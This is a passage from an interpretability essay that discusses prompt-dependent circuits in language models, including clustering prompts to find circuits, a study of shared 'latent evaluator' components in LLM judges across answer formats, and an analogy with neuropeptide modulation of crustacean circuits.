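Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They score how much each edge contributes on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find a circuit for each cluster. The method separated different tasks perfectly in all three mixtures they tried. For the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit transferred, it mostly put the variants in different clusters. The resulting circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other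 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Within a task, the researchers set the number of groups themselves, so they have not shown that the method can discover how many mechanisms a task involves.

### The same judgement in two answer formats

Asking for an answer in a different format can also change the circuit. People often use language models to grade text, and a model's judgment may depend on whether the prompt asks for a rating or a yes-or-no answer. In one case, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

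Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced circuits in five models on five grading tasks. For each task they used the same material with two answer formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and a choice of labels. They call the part the two circuits share the latent evaluator and the rest task formatters. When Gemma-3-12B judged whether sentences were grammatical, three of the 17 attention heads they analysed belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the label circuit.

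Overlap alone does not show that the shared part carries the judgement. To test whether it does, the team recorded the shared part's activations while the model processed a prompt that deserved the top rating, then inserted them while it processed a label prompt that should have led to a negative answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the answer became positive.

| Model | Grammar | Whether one sentence follows from another | Similarity | Reviews | Answer quality |
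|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100* | 99 | 100 | 66 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25* | 4 | – | 0 | 22* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15 | 4 | 50 | 0 | 8* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92* | 4 | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 1 | 97 | 1 | 5* |

\* 26 or fewer pairs of prompts.

For Qwen2.5-7B, this is strong evidence that the model makes a judgement it can express in either format. The insertion usually failed elsewhere. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures in the second column to competition among three possible labels, and those on reviews and answer quality to formatters that become more selective in larger models. Neither explains the 5 per cent for similarity in Qwen2.5-14B or the zero for grammar in Gemma-3-27B. They also acknowledge that a failure could mean that the activity of the "shared" part depends on the format. But steering the activations along a single direction still shifted the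 output in cases where inserting the whole pattern failed, which favours their account.

They also checked whether the shared part was specific to judging. Setting it to zero destroyed the models' judgements. In four of the models, this generally harmed performance on knowledge questions less than removing an equal number of random components. In Gemma-3-12B, however, accuracy on clinical questions fell from 79 to 18 per cent, but only to 56 per cent after random removals. The shared part can therefore be fairly specialized in one model and serve several purposes in another.

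### Prompts and peptides compared

A peptide and a prompt can both change which connections matter. In the membrane equation, a peptide changes a conductance or how it opens, whereas the signals the circuit processes arrive through voltages and synapses. In a language model, by contrast, the instruction and the material it applies to are both tokens that enter the same residual stream and pass through the same weights.

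Prompts and other context inputs can scale connections, as peptides do, as well as add to activity. A context input that shifts a tanh unit also changes its gain. In a transformer, the prompt determines which tokens an attention head reads from, so it can strengthen or weaken the path between two tokens. A peptide's release can also depend on the circuit it modulates, since LG limits MCN1's release of the peptide that excites LG.

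The difference matters most for experiments, because a physiologist can add proctolin to the dish and leave everything else alone. Changing a prompt from "rate this from 1 to 5" to "true or false" changes the context, the model's input tokens and the answers it can give. If the circuit changes, any of these could be the reason. The material can also act as context, since a sentence in a document may alter how the model treats the rest. The networks of Tsuda and colleagues and of Costacurta and colleagues are closer to the ganglion in this respect, because an experimenter can set the modulatory signal separately from the stimulus.

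The way a network switches between circuits matters less for the narrower question of whether fixed connections can support several functional circuits. The multitask networks switched with an added input, and the rhythm-switching networks switched with a brief pulse that ended before most of the rhythm took place.

### Testing a circuit on new inputs

A circuit explanation needs to specify the inputs it covers, just as a description of the pyloric circuit should list which modulators were present. An explanation that fails on other inputs can still be right for the original ones, but its failure shows that the model does not always perform the task this way.

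The average score over a dataset can hide such failures. If a circuit scores 0.95 on four-fifths of the prompts and 0.2 on the rest, its average is 0.80, which many researchers would accept as faithful. Scores for individual prompts would reveal the low-scoring group. Researchers can then search for a circuit on that group alone and test each circuit on the other's prompts. A low score on these tests is informative only if the circuit found on the same prompts scores higher at the same size, because some prompts may need larger circuits.

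A circuit that works in two contexts may be two circuits combined, so success on new inputs also needs checking. One test is to ablate the same edges in each context. If some edges matter only for addition and others only for entity binding, calling the whole set "the mechanism" is misleading. Moving activations from one context to the other is a stronger test of whether the contexts share a part, as the judging experiments show, although a failed transfer is hard to interpret.

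Where researchers can vary the context gradually, intermediate values are worth testing as well, since only those values separated Tsuda and colleagues' 29 networks.
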